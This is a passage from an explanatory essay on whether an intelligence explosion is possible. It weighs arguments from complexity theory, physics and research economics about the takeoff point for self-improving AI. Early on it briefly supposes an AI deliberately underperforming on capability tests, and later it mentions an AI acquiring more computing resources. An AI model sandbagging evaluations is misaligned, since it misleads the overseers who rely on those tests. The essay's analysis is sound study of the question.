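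The accuracy still comes from a test, though, so a system could save time by training on the test questions or by giving up abilities the test leaves out. The laboratory can guard against this by using new questions and checking a wide range of abilities. But making training faster is only part of AI research, and a system might be excellent at it without ever thinking of a new method.

The definition of the takeoff point suggests a more direct test, which measures design ability by what a designer produces. A laboratory could have an AI system build a successor, give both the same time and computers to build another system, and see which builds the better one. Comparing the designer with its successor this way requires no human score, but the laboratory would still need a way to rank the two final systems, and each trial could take months.

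Goodhart's law is also no obstacle to an explosion in an ability that nobody tests. An explosion needs only one self-amplifying ability, whatever people call it. Chalmers adds that the correlation between this ability and others has to hold only within some type of system that designers can build, even if it fails for AI in general. He also points out that a system with the ability to design need not have the other abilities itself, as long as it can create systems that do. For example, a system that is very bad at law might still design one that is good at it.

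This reply is compatible with the measurement argument, because both imply that takeoff need not begin at the human score. But the reply does mean that failure on human-level tests is not always reassuring. Tests of programming and AI research are fairly close to the ability that matters, so a system that fails all of them without deliberately underperforming is probably still below the takeoff point. Failing a bar exam is much weaker evidence of that.

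## What computational complexity rules out

A machine can start an intelligence explosion only if it can design a better machine, whatever it scores on human tests. Computer scientists have a well-developed theory of which problems computers can solve and how long solving them takes. The theory's limits apply to every computer, but nobody has shown that they prevent a machine from designing a better one, though several critics have used the theory to argue that an explosion is impossible or would soon end.

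### Impossible problems and hard ones

A problem is *undecidable* if no program can give the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. The usual proof, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, runs as follows:

1. Imagine a program H that can always tell whether another program will finish.
2. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would finish if it read its own text. D then does the opposite: it runs forever if H predicts a finish, and stops if H predicts that the program will run forever.
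3. When D reads its own text, H's prediction is wrong either way.
4. So H cannot exist.

The proof does not depend on speed, so a faster computer is no help.

Other problems are solvable but may take too long. *Complexity classes* group problems by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input, n. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting is in P. Merge sort, a common method, can sort a million names in about 20 million steps.

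The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, though they may be slow to find. One is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Checking one assignment is easy, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments. The *P versus NP* question is whether every problem in NP is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. SAT is *NP-complete*, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for everything in NP. Problems at least as hard as SAT are called *NP-hard*.

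These labels usually describe the worst case, meaning the hardest problem of each size. The typical case can be much easier. The travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people have nevertheless solved it for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

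### Exponential growth against harder problems

Walsh argues that even exponential growth in computing cannot overcome computational complexity. Such growth will never make an undecidable problem decidable, and it is too slow to offset a running time that grows faster than exponentially.

In each row of the table, a computer can at first solve problems up to size 20. Its speed then doubles 20 times, which makes it about a million times faster.

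| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 20 | 21 million |
| n² | 20 | 20,480 |
| 2ⁿ | 20 | 40 |
| n! | 20 | 24 |

The last row, n!, or n × (n − 1) × ... × 1, is the number of orders in which a salesman could visit n cities. At one doubling every two years, 40 years of progress would add only four cities.

But nobody solves the problem by trying every order, and the people who found the best route through 85,900 cities used much better methods. The table describes particular methods, so a designer that finds a better one moves to a different row. An NP-hard problem may have no method that is fast in every case, but it can have one that is fast in most of the cases that come up.

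Walsh accepts that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI researchers mostly use heuristics, methods that usually work but are not guaranteed to. He replies that heuristics have fundamental limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate solutions to some classes of problem.

He is right that such limits exist. In one version of SAT, each clause contains three variables, and random choices of true and false satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average. If P differs from NP, no fast method can guarantee satisfying a noticeably larger fraction for every formula, even when all of a formula's clauses can be true together. But this limit also applies only to worst-case guarantees. It doesn't restrict how well a heuristic can do on the formulas that engineers need to solve.

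In his reply, Yampolskiy agrees that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but says a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggests that quantum computers or hypercomputers might avoid the limits. This suggestion is less convincing, because nobody knows a fast quantum method for NP-complete problems, and hypercomputers, which would compute things no Turing machine can, are hypothetical.

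Undecidability affects self-improvement directly. No program can determine, for every possible rewrite of its own code, whether the rewrite is an improvement, since it can't even determine whether every rewrite will finish running. But it can ignore the rewrites it can't evaluate. A Gödel machine, for example, acts only on rewrites it has proved useful. Human programmers also improve programs without being able to solve the halting problem.

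### Extendible methods and computational classes

McDermott (2012) makes the stronger claim, in *Theorem (informal statement)*, that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. These are the easily improved methods that Chalmers expects to lead from AI to AI+.

McDermott's formal version requires each round of improvement to produce a program that can solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in some NP-complete class. The size increases each round, so the first program might handle every SAT formula with 100 variables and the next every formula with 200. Roughly speaking, a method that could continue this forever would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which is impossible if P differs from NP.

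Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agreed that P probably differs from NP, but replied that an intelligence explosion does not need a method like this. It needs programs that improve themselves until they vastly outperform people, and people can't quickly solve every SAT formula with 100 variables either. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott accepted this reply.

McDermott also objected that Chalmers had not shown that existing methods can be extended far enough, which the reply does not address. Chalmers answers that a small, finite extension is enough, because he uses extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+. After that, he relies on the proportionality thesis, which P versus NP does not settle.

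The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from computability, which concerns what machines can compute given unlimited time. As Chalmers reports the argument, Bringsjord put ordinary computers in a class called M2, whose machines can compute only what a Turing machine can. He put more powerful machines in a class called M3. He argued that a machine in M2 can never create one in M3, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. He also argued that human beings are in M3 and AI is confined to M2, in which case AI could not even reach the human level.

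Chalmers makes four replies:

- AI++ does not have to be in M3. If people are in M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and the class has room for enormous differences in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it.
- If physical processes beyond M2 exist, an AI in M2 might be able to use them. The theory excludes only creation from the AI's own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs, so an AI that could handle physical materials might assemble a machine in M3.
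- There is little reason to believe that people are in M3.
- If people are in M3, some natural process must put them there, and engineers might use the same process in an AI.

The point about mice and Einstein is enough to defeat the main argument. Designers above and below a takeoff point could both be in M2, so Bringsjord's classes are too broad to show whether such a point exists or where it is.

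### Naam's quadratic law

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam takes a more useful approach by asking how quickly design gets harder as the thing being designed becomes more capable. He compares this to computational chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Exact calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows with the square of the system's size.

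Naam argues that there will be no takeoff if designing intelligence is also an N² problem. Gwern quotes his original wording, in which an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, so the process would fail immediately. In Naam's updated text, the successor is 40% more intelligent than the AI, the next one is 19% more intelligent again, and the series levels off at an overall doubling.

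The updated numbers are right. Let the makers have a capability of 1, and let them build a system at level 2 in one generation. By the N² law this costs 2² = 4 units of work, so a designer at level x does 4x units per generation. It can build a system at the level N where N² = 4x, so f(x) = 2√x. The levels are then:

1 → 2 → 2.83 → 3.36 → 3.67 → 3.83 → ...

The intelligence levels of successive AIs approach 4. Going from 2 to 2.83 is a gain of 41%, and going from 2.83 to 3.36 is a gain of 19%. Naam's figure of 70% is 1/√2, but the correct ratio is √2, so he seems to have divided where he should have multiplied. Gwern also points out that an AI could always copy itself, so its best successor would be at least as intelligent as it is.

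So the law implies that capability reaches a ceiling at four times that of the makers, without an explosion. Every generation before the ceiling is still an improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts any such loop as recursive self-improvement, and in its terms this is one whose gains quickly fizzle out.

Under this law, a designer at any level below the ceiling can improve on itself, because 2√x is greater than x for every x between 0 and 4. Naam does not mention what this implies for the takeoff point. A designer with a hundredth of the human team's capability would build a system at 0.2, which would build one at 0.89, which would build one at 1.89, overtaking the team in three generations. This is hard to believe of very weak designers, since a mouse can't design anything. But if the law holds as stated, self-improvement could begin far below the human level.

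### More time, faster generations and more computers

The ceiling at 4 depends on giving every generation the same amount of time. A designer at 4 can do 16 units of work per generation, and a system at 8 takes 64 units, so the designer needs four generations to build one. The system at 8 can then build one at 16 in eight more. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so capability keeps rising at a steady average rate instead of exploding.

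Speed could change this more drastically. Let each generation take a year at first, and let every new designer work faster in proportion to its capability, on top of doing better work. The result depends on how the designers use the extra speed:

- *They do the same amount of work and finish sooner.* The system at 3.91 arrives after about 2.7 years instead of six, but the ceiling is still 4.
- *They keep working for the full year.* A designer at level x now does 4x² units of work, so it can build a system at 2x. Capability goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling every year, although design is still an N² problem.

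Faster generations therefore reach the ceiling sooner but do not raise it, unless the designers use their speed to do more work. If they do, capability can grow exponentially despite quadratic difficulty for as long as speed keeps rising. If speed stopped rising at 100 times the original, capability would again have a ceiling, which for a one-year generation would be 400 times the makers' capability.

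Adding computers has the same effect as making them faster, provided that the work divides well among them. Gwern objects that Naam assumes fixed resources, although an intelligent system could acquire more. Under the N² law, capability can double every generation if the number of computers doubles too. But 30 doublings would then take about a billion times as many computers, so the limit would be hardware rather than design.

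Naam offers Intel as evidence that feedback of this kind does not lead to runaway improvement. Intel used tens of thousands of people and, he guesses, millions of processor cores to design better processors, which it then used to design the next ones. The time for each doubling stayed roughly constant. Because better tools did not shorten the cycle, this is reasonable evidence that chip design gets harder as chips get better. It is weaker evidence about AI that does the designing itself, since Intel's engineers did not think any faster with each generation of chips.

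### How the cost of design fixes the takeoff point

Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of creating intelligence is linear or very close to it. He bases this partly on graphs by a reader, Paul Baumbart, who tried several rates of difficulty. The table shows the same calculation for six of them. In every row, the makers are at intelligence level 1 and can build a system at level 2 in one generation, and every generation has the same time and resources.

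| Cost of designing a mind of level N | Next levels after 1 | Takeoff point | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| N⁰·⁹ | 2, 4.3, 10.2, 26.3 | 0.002 | none |
| N | 2, 4, 8, 16 | any level above 0 | none |
| N¹·¹ | 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11.2 | any level above 0 | 2,048 |
| N² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | any level above 0 | 4 |
| N³ | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | any level above 0 | 2.83 |
| eᴺ | 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | 0.16 | 3.15 |

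If the work required rises faster than N, capability reaches a ceiling, as Naam found. But when the work rises as N¹·¹, the ceiling is over 2,000 times the makers' capability, and the systems pass 1,000 times that capability in the 25th generation. Most people would call that an explosion even though the series converges. Gwern makes the same objection, arguing that neither Good nor the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge claimed that growth had to continue forever, and that what matters is that it ends far above the human level.

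The rows for N³ and eᴺ show why the complexity class alone does not determine much about an intelligence explosion. An exponential eventually rises faster than any power of N, but between levels 2 and 3 it rises less steeply than N³, so its ceiling here is slightly higher. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as problems become arbitrarily large, whereas the outcome of an intelligence explosion depends on the difficulty of the next few improvements, which could rise steeply or gently in either class.

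The exponential row also has a true takeoff point, at 0.16. In that row, building even a level 0 mind takes one unit of work, so a designer that can barely do that much has little capacity left to build anything better than itself. A threshold can come from a fixed minimum of work like this one, or from increasing returns at low capability, as in the earlier worked example.

Complexity could therefore determine whether a takeoff point exists and where it lies, by setting how steeply the work needed for design rises. All the takeoff points in the table are below level 1, the level of the human makers, because the example assumes that humans can build something better than themselves.

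### Gwern's reply

Gwern addresses a broader argument, that complexity will keep AI from making much difference to the world. He reconstructs it from Naam and others, roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that require intelligence belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can.
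4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run.

If each AI has only small effects, the argument continues, then all AIs together will have only small effects too.

He replies to the claim about hard classes that hardness proofs usually concern exact, general solutions in the worst case. Someone with a practical problem can accept an approximate answer, use a randomized method that is very occasionally wrong, or specialize in the cases that come up. They can also change the problem, for example by putting white lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way. His planning examples include a program that solved a SAT problem with 108 million clauses.

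The claim that the best agent will be only slightly ahead leaves out constant factors. Two agents' running times can grow at the same rate as problems get larger, while one agent is thousands of times faster because it has better code or specialized chips. This objection is strong for tasks that take about N² steps on a problem of size N, where a million times more computing allows problems a thousand times as large, but weak for tasks that have no shortcut and take 2ᴺ steps, where the same increase adds only about 20 to N.

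He compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, to show that small advantages can bring large rewards. Based on their ratings, Komodo's expected score in a single game is about 94%. If each game is a win or a loss, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can also compound over time, as they do for investors. Even AIs with no new abilities could change society through their numbers alone, because their owners could run copies on all the hardware they owned.

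These replies refute the argument that AI cannot have large effects, but they support an intelligence explosion less directly. A program that beats Carlsen in nearly every match may be no better than before at designing chess programs. Copying helps only if many copies can design something that one cannot. The points about approximation, better methods and resources matter more for the takeoff point, because they apply to designing AI as well as to playing chess.

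Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P versus NP is not about the differences between humans and machines. If P differs from NP, the limit applies to digital computers and plausibly to brains too. To outdo people, machines would only need heuristics that are better than the ones we evolved, even if still imperfect.

### Research mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of whether worst-case hardness predicts what AI can do. No program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, and deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-complete. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, inferred from such problems that people who work on the hardest ones will never run out of work. Gwern replied that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same way, and that programs already beat people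 at both.

Later results support the reply. AI systems at first scored very low on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from the research organization Epoch AI. Later systems scored higher, even though the worst-case difficulty of proof search had not changed.

People wrote these problems to have definite answers that a program can check, so they are not a random sample of mathematics. Many true statements may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. The scores are therefore compatible with every theorem about the difficulty of proof, but they show that those theorems did not help predict how AI would perform on problems that mathematicians thought worth setting.

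### The unknown difficulty of designing AI

Nobody has established the computational complexity of designing a better AI, partly because it is not yet a problem in the mathematical sense. Complexity theory deals with problems that have a precisely defined input, a size and a test for a correct answer. A researcher would have to specify which tasks the new AI must do better, how much computing it may use and what counts as the size of the problem.

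Naam's law does not fill this gap, because Naam takes N² from chemistry by analogy. In a simulation, N is the size of the physical system, and doubling it gives each particle twice as many others to interact with. Naam gives no reason why the difficulty of designing a mind should also grow with the square of its capability.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves give a different argument for rising difficulty. In a passage that Walsh quotes, they describe a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system such as the mind. This observation about the history of science may well hold for AI, but it does not give a rate, and the table shows how much depends on whether difficulty rises like N¹·¹ or like N². *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), a friendly rebuttal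 of Naam, compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, whose terms nobody knows precisely enough.

Even a proof that designing a better AI is NP-hard would not settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Gwern lists training deep neural networks among the tasks in hard complexity classes, and finding the best possible settings for a network is NP-hard in general. Developers still train very large networks because they need settings that work well and don't need a guarantee that those settings are the best. An AI designing its successor would likewise only have to find a design better than its own.

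## What physical law rules out

Complexity theory is about how many steps a computation needs. Physics limits how many steps a machine can take each second, how much information it can store and how much heat it gives off. These limits apply to both brains and computers.

### Heat and Landauer's principle

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

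Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why erasing a bit can produce heat. The laws of motion never turn two different physical states into the same state, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. The computer may only move it to another bit, but if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it heats them.

Only operations that lose information have this minimum energy use. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses nothing, because the output reveals the input. AND loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only operations that lose no information, and according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), this reversible computing has no known minimum energy use in classical physics. Real machines make errors, though, and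 Lloyd points out that correcting them requires erasing bits. A reversible computer would therefore still give off some heat, but could give off far less than today's chips.

### Speed and the Margolus–Levitin bound

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin found that a system with average energy E can perform at most 4E/h simple operations a second, where h is Planck's constant and E is the energy above the system's lowest possible state. One joule therefore allows about 6 × 10³³ operations a second. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof:

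1. To perform an operation, a system has to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it started in. In quantum mechanics, this means that the overlap S between the two states is zero.
2. The starting state is a mixture of states with definite energies Eₙ, in proportions pₙ that add up to 1. After time t, the real part of S is the sum of pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h).
3. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term shows that the real part of S is at least 1 − 4Et/h, plus a multiple of the imaginary part.
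4. When S is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. The change therefore takes at least h/4E.

The bound has held up. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) still treats it as fundamental and identifies which systems reach it. Dividing the energy among many processors does not increase the total number of operations per second. Lloyd notes that a thousand logic gates with a thousandth of the energy each would each run a thousandth as fast.

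Lloyd applied the bound to one kilogram of matter. Its energy is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²), which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. But a computer that used all this energy would have to turn its matter into radiation at almost 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun's output.

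For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's figure is about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Reaching that rate requires almost perfectly reversible computing, because if every operation erased a bit at body temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the earth. For any computer that erases bits as it works, heat is a far tighter limit than the Margolus–Levitin bound.

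### Memory and the speed of light

Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits the information in a region of radius R that contains energy E. The maximum is 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a brain with a mass of 1.4 kilograms and a radius of 7 centimetres, the limit is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits.

Only black holes reach Bekenstein's bound. Lloyd estimates that his one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. For the brain to reach the bound, each of its 86 billion neurons would have to store more than that.

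The speed of light matters more in practice, because it limits how large a fast machine can be. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that year. A neuron that fires 200 times a second sends a signal every 5 milliseconds, and in that time light travels 1,500 kilometres. A machine that worked at a neuron's pace could therefore be as large as a country and still keep its parts synchronised, but one that worked a million times faster would have to fit within 1.5 metres.

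A larger machine can still run fast if its parts work mostly independently. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, each bit could change about 10¹⁰ times while a signal crossed the machine. Light-speed delay therefore favours many separate thinkers over a single large one, which matters if some steps in designing an AI have to happen in one mind.

### The room above the brain

The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses 97 watts on average, so the brain gets roughly 20 watts. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows 20 watts to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

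Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, or what should count as one. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, instead estimated how many floating point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic of AI programs) a computer would need each second to do the brain's tasks. After consulting more than 30 experts, he found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

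The limit of 7 × 10²¹ is in bits erased per second, while Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ for the brain is in FLOP per second, and one FLOP can erase several bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes about 10. In its example, a FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, which loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. On that assumption, 20 watts allows about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. This is 700,000 times Carlsmith's figure, rather than the seven million times that dividing the original two numbers would suggest.

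The table compares the energy efficiency of chips with that of a 20-watt brain, for different estimates of what it takes to match the brain:

| FLOP per second needed to match the brain | H100 chip | Practical limit of current chip technology | Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3 times the brain | 600 times | 70 million times |
| 10¹⁵ | 1/36 of the brain | 6 times | 700,000 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 1/3,600 | 1/17 | 7,000 times |
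| 10²¹ | 1/36,000,000 | 1/170,000 | 0.7 times |

Ho and colleagues estimated the practical limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips, by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. A transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum to hold a bit reliably, and they assume that even a very lean 4-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. They left out reversible circuits and other new technologies, which might do better. Forethought estimates that the Landauer limit allows roughly three million times the efficiency of chips in 2025.

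In the last row of the table, even a computer at the Landauer limit would need about 30 watts to match the brain. Carlsmith thinks this case is unlikely. Even if it held, people would not be at the physical limit of intelligence, because a computer can use more power than the brain's 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

### How far away the ceiling is

The energy figures mostly support Chalmers's view that human processing is not close to the physical limits. His inference that evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the upper limit of intelligence is less well supported, because a machine with a million times the brain's computing power might use it poorly.

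Walsh agrees that the physical limits on electronic or quantum machines are probably much higher than the biological limits on brains. He is more concerned about limits that emerge from complex systems, such as Dunbar's number. Among primates, average social group size rises with brain size, which suggests that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Nobody could have derived this limit from a physical one such as the speed of light. Walsh argues that intelligence is also complex, so it may have similar limits not far above the human level.

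Physics cannot exclude limits on intelligence that are lower than the physical ones, but Dunbar's number is a poor example. It rises with brain size, and engineers could presumably build a machine with a larger brain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists better candidates. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program for the same hardware, the training data may lack information that some skills require, and the design of the first AI in the series may restrict its successors. Any of these could end an explosion long before it reached a physical limit.

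Forethought estimates that better software could make AI about 10¹² times more efficient at using computation. It starts by assuming that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for about 30 years. It also assumes that a future GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ FLOP to train, so matching human efficiency would be a 10⁵-fold gain. Improving on the brain, for example with better data and without biological constraints, would add a further gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. The midpoint of the combined gain is 10¹². None of this follows from a law of physics, and the size of the second gain is especially a matter of judgement. The estimate is a reasonable guess that there is a lot of room for improvement, but it can't refute Walsh.

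A ceiling just above human intelligence would have to limit machines that use a data centre's power to nearly the same level as brains that run on 20 watts. That could happen if the limit came from the problems themselves, as in a game that both players already play perfectly.

### Whether speed is intelligence, and whether intelligence has a maximum

Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could be more intelligent than a player who never loses, and faster computers would change nothing. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but the search would take far too long in practice. Players can therefore keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

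The real world might be like chess in this respect. Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and Shane Legg turned this definition into a score from 0 to 1 by averaging an agent's expected performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but computers can run only approximations of it.

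Whether an upper bound like this rules out an explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a score I has a maximum of 1, the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as I approaches that maximum. Raising I from 0.98 to 0.99 is a gain of about 1% on the original scale but doubles the rescaled score. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but adds that in a competitive society a tiny advantage might decide who survives. He doubts that people are already near the maximum, but says he cannot rule it out.

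Hutter also asks whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one. Suppose a computer simulates a whole society and then runs the simulation twice as fast. The inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If only one inhabitant sped up, that person could think longer about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, but would also wait longer for new information. If two programs always give the same answers, it seems odd to call the faster one more intelligent. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, partly because many programs give better answers when they have more time.

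The takeoff point does not depend on whether speed counts as intelligence, because speed adds to design ability either way. But if a researcher thinks a hundred times faster while experiments take as long as before, the researcher is in the same position as Hutter's sped-up inhabitant.

Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible if computing resources stayed fixed, even if algorithms improved. He gave no calculation to support this, and his view conflicts with Forethought's estimate of how much software could improve. Known physical limits are consistent with either view.

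### How physics affects the starting point

Physical processes take time, which limits how fast a series of machines can improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time. Redesigning a scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) can take seconds, developing a better training method can take months, and replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips) can take decades. The fast cycles affect only a small part of an AI system, so they probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

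Capability can grow extremely fast even if the generation time has a minimum. If capability doubles every generation and the minimum is one month, it would rise about 4,000-fold in a year, while a minimum of two years would stretch the same 12 doublings over 24 years. In the paper's forecast, growth speeds up while machines take over from human researchers, continues at a fast exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and then levels off towards a ceiling.

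Energy can also move the takeoff point, because it limits how many designs a laboratory can try. Suppose a laboratory has 100 megawatts for 100 days, and training one candidate successor takes 10²⁶ FLOP. With chips as efficient as the H100, running at full speed, it can train 12 candidates. An AI designer that needs 50 attempts to find something better than itself is below the takeoff point. If chips become ten times as efficient, the laboratory can train 120 candidates, and the same designer is above it. At the practical limit of chip efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, the laboratory could train about 2,500 candidates, which might be enough for a much weaker designer to succeed.

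Electricity was a small part of the cost of AI when an H100 sold for about $30,000, since running one for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. Even if chips had been free, computing would have become only about 11 times cheaper. Further savings would have required cheaper power or more efficient chips.

These costs affect how soon machines could replace people. At the same prices, a chip and its electricity cost about 75 cents an hour when spread over five years. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, one chip would be enough, leaving aside memory and software. If it takes 10¹⁷, the cost rises to $75 an hour, and if it takes 10²¹, to $750,000. In the last case, machines as capable as people could exist for a long time without replacing many researchers. But a cheaper, weaker machine might already be able to improve itself.

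Physics affects the takeoff point through the resources and time each design attempt takes, and neither has a fixed relation to the human level. The limits on heat, speed, memory and distance also do not determine which arrangements of matter are good at design. They apply equally to gorillas and people, whose neurons use similar amounts of energy, yet only people have built computers. Known physical law allows the takeoff point to be far below or far above the human level.

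## What measurements of AI research say about the threshold

Neither complexity theory nor physics shows how hard it is to design better AI, so economists have tried to estimate this from the history of AI research. They compare how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this comparison as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work AI can do on given hardware.

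They ask what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same:

1. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.
3. With twice as many researchers, it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

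At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much research, and the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time as before. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, it takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days:

| r | Length of the first five doublings (days) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
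| 0.8 | 30, 36, 42, 50, 60 | growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | efficiency passes every bound within 275 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 | efficiency passes every bound within 81 days |

In the last two rows, physical limits would end the growth before then. Growth in the first row is still fast by ordinary standards, since efficiency would rise 64-fold in the first 290 days and another 64-fold in the next 820 days.

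The human level is relevant to the condition that r is above 1 only through the assumption that AI does all the research. Many copies of a weaker system might satisfy that assumption too.

AI can also be above the takeoff point without meeting the condition. At r = 0.8, each generation of AI still builds a better one, so f(x) is greater than x, but the improvements come more and more slowly. So r determines whether self-improvement becomes an explosion after AI has taken over the research.

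### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that steady progress in many industries has required more and more researchers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

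Thorstad uses this kind of evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that if good ideas become harder to find, each improvement to AI should take more research effort than the last, and growth should slow down instead of exploding.

The evidence shows diminishing returns, but r can still be above 1. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. Chips could not do the research themselves, but if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall in what each researcher achieved.

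For the US economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply an r of about 0.3. Research productivity can therefore fall whether r is above or below 1. Thorstad is right that an explosion needs returns that don't diminish too quickly, but only data on AI can show how quickly they diminish in AI research.

### Estimates for AI software

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and effort doubles every 12 months, r is 12/9, or about 1.33.

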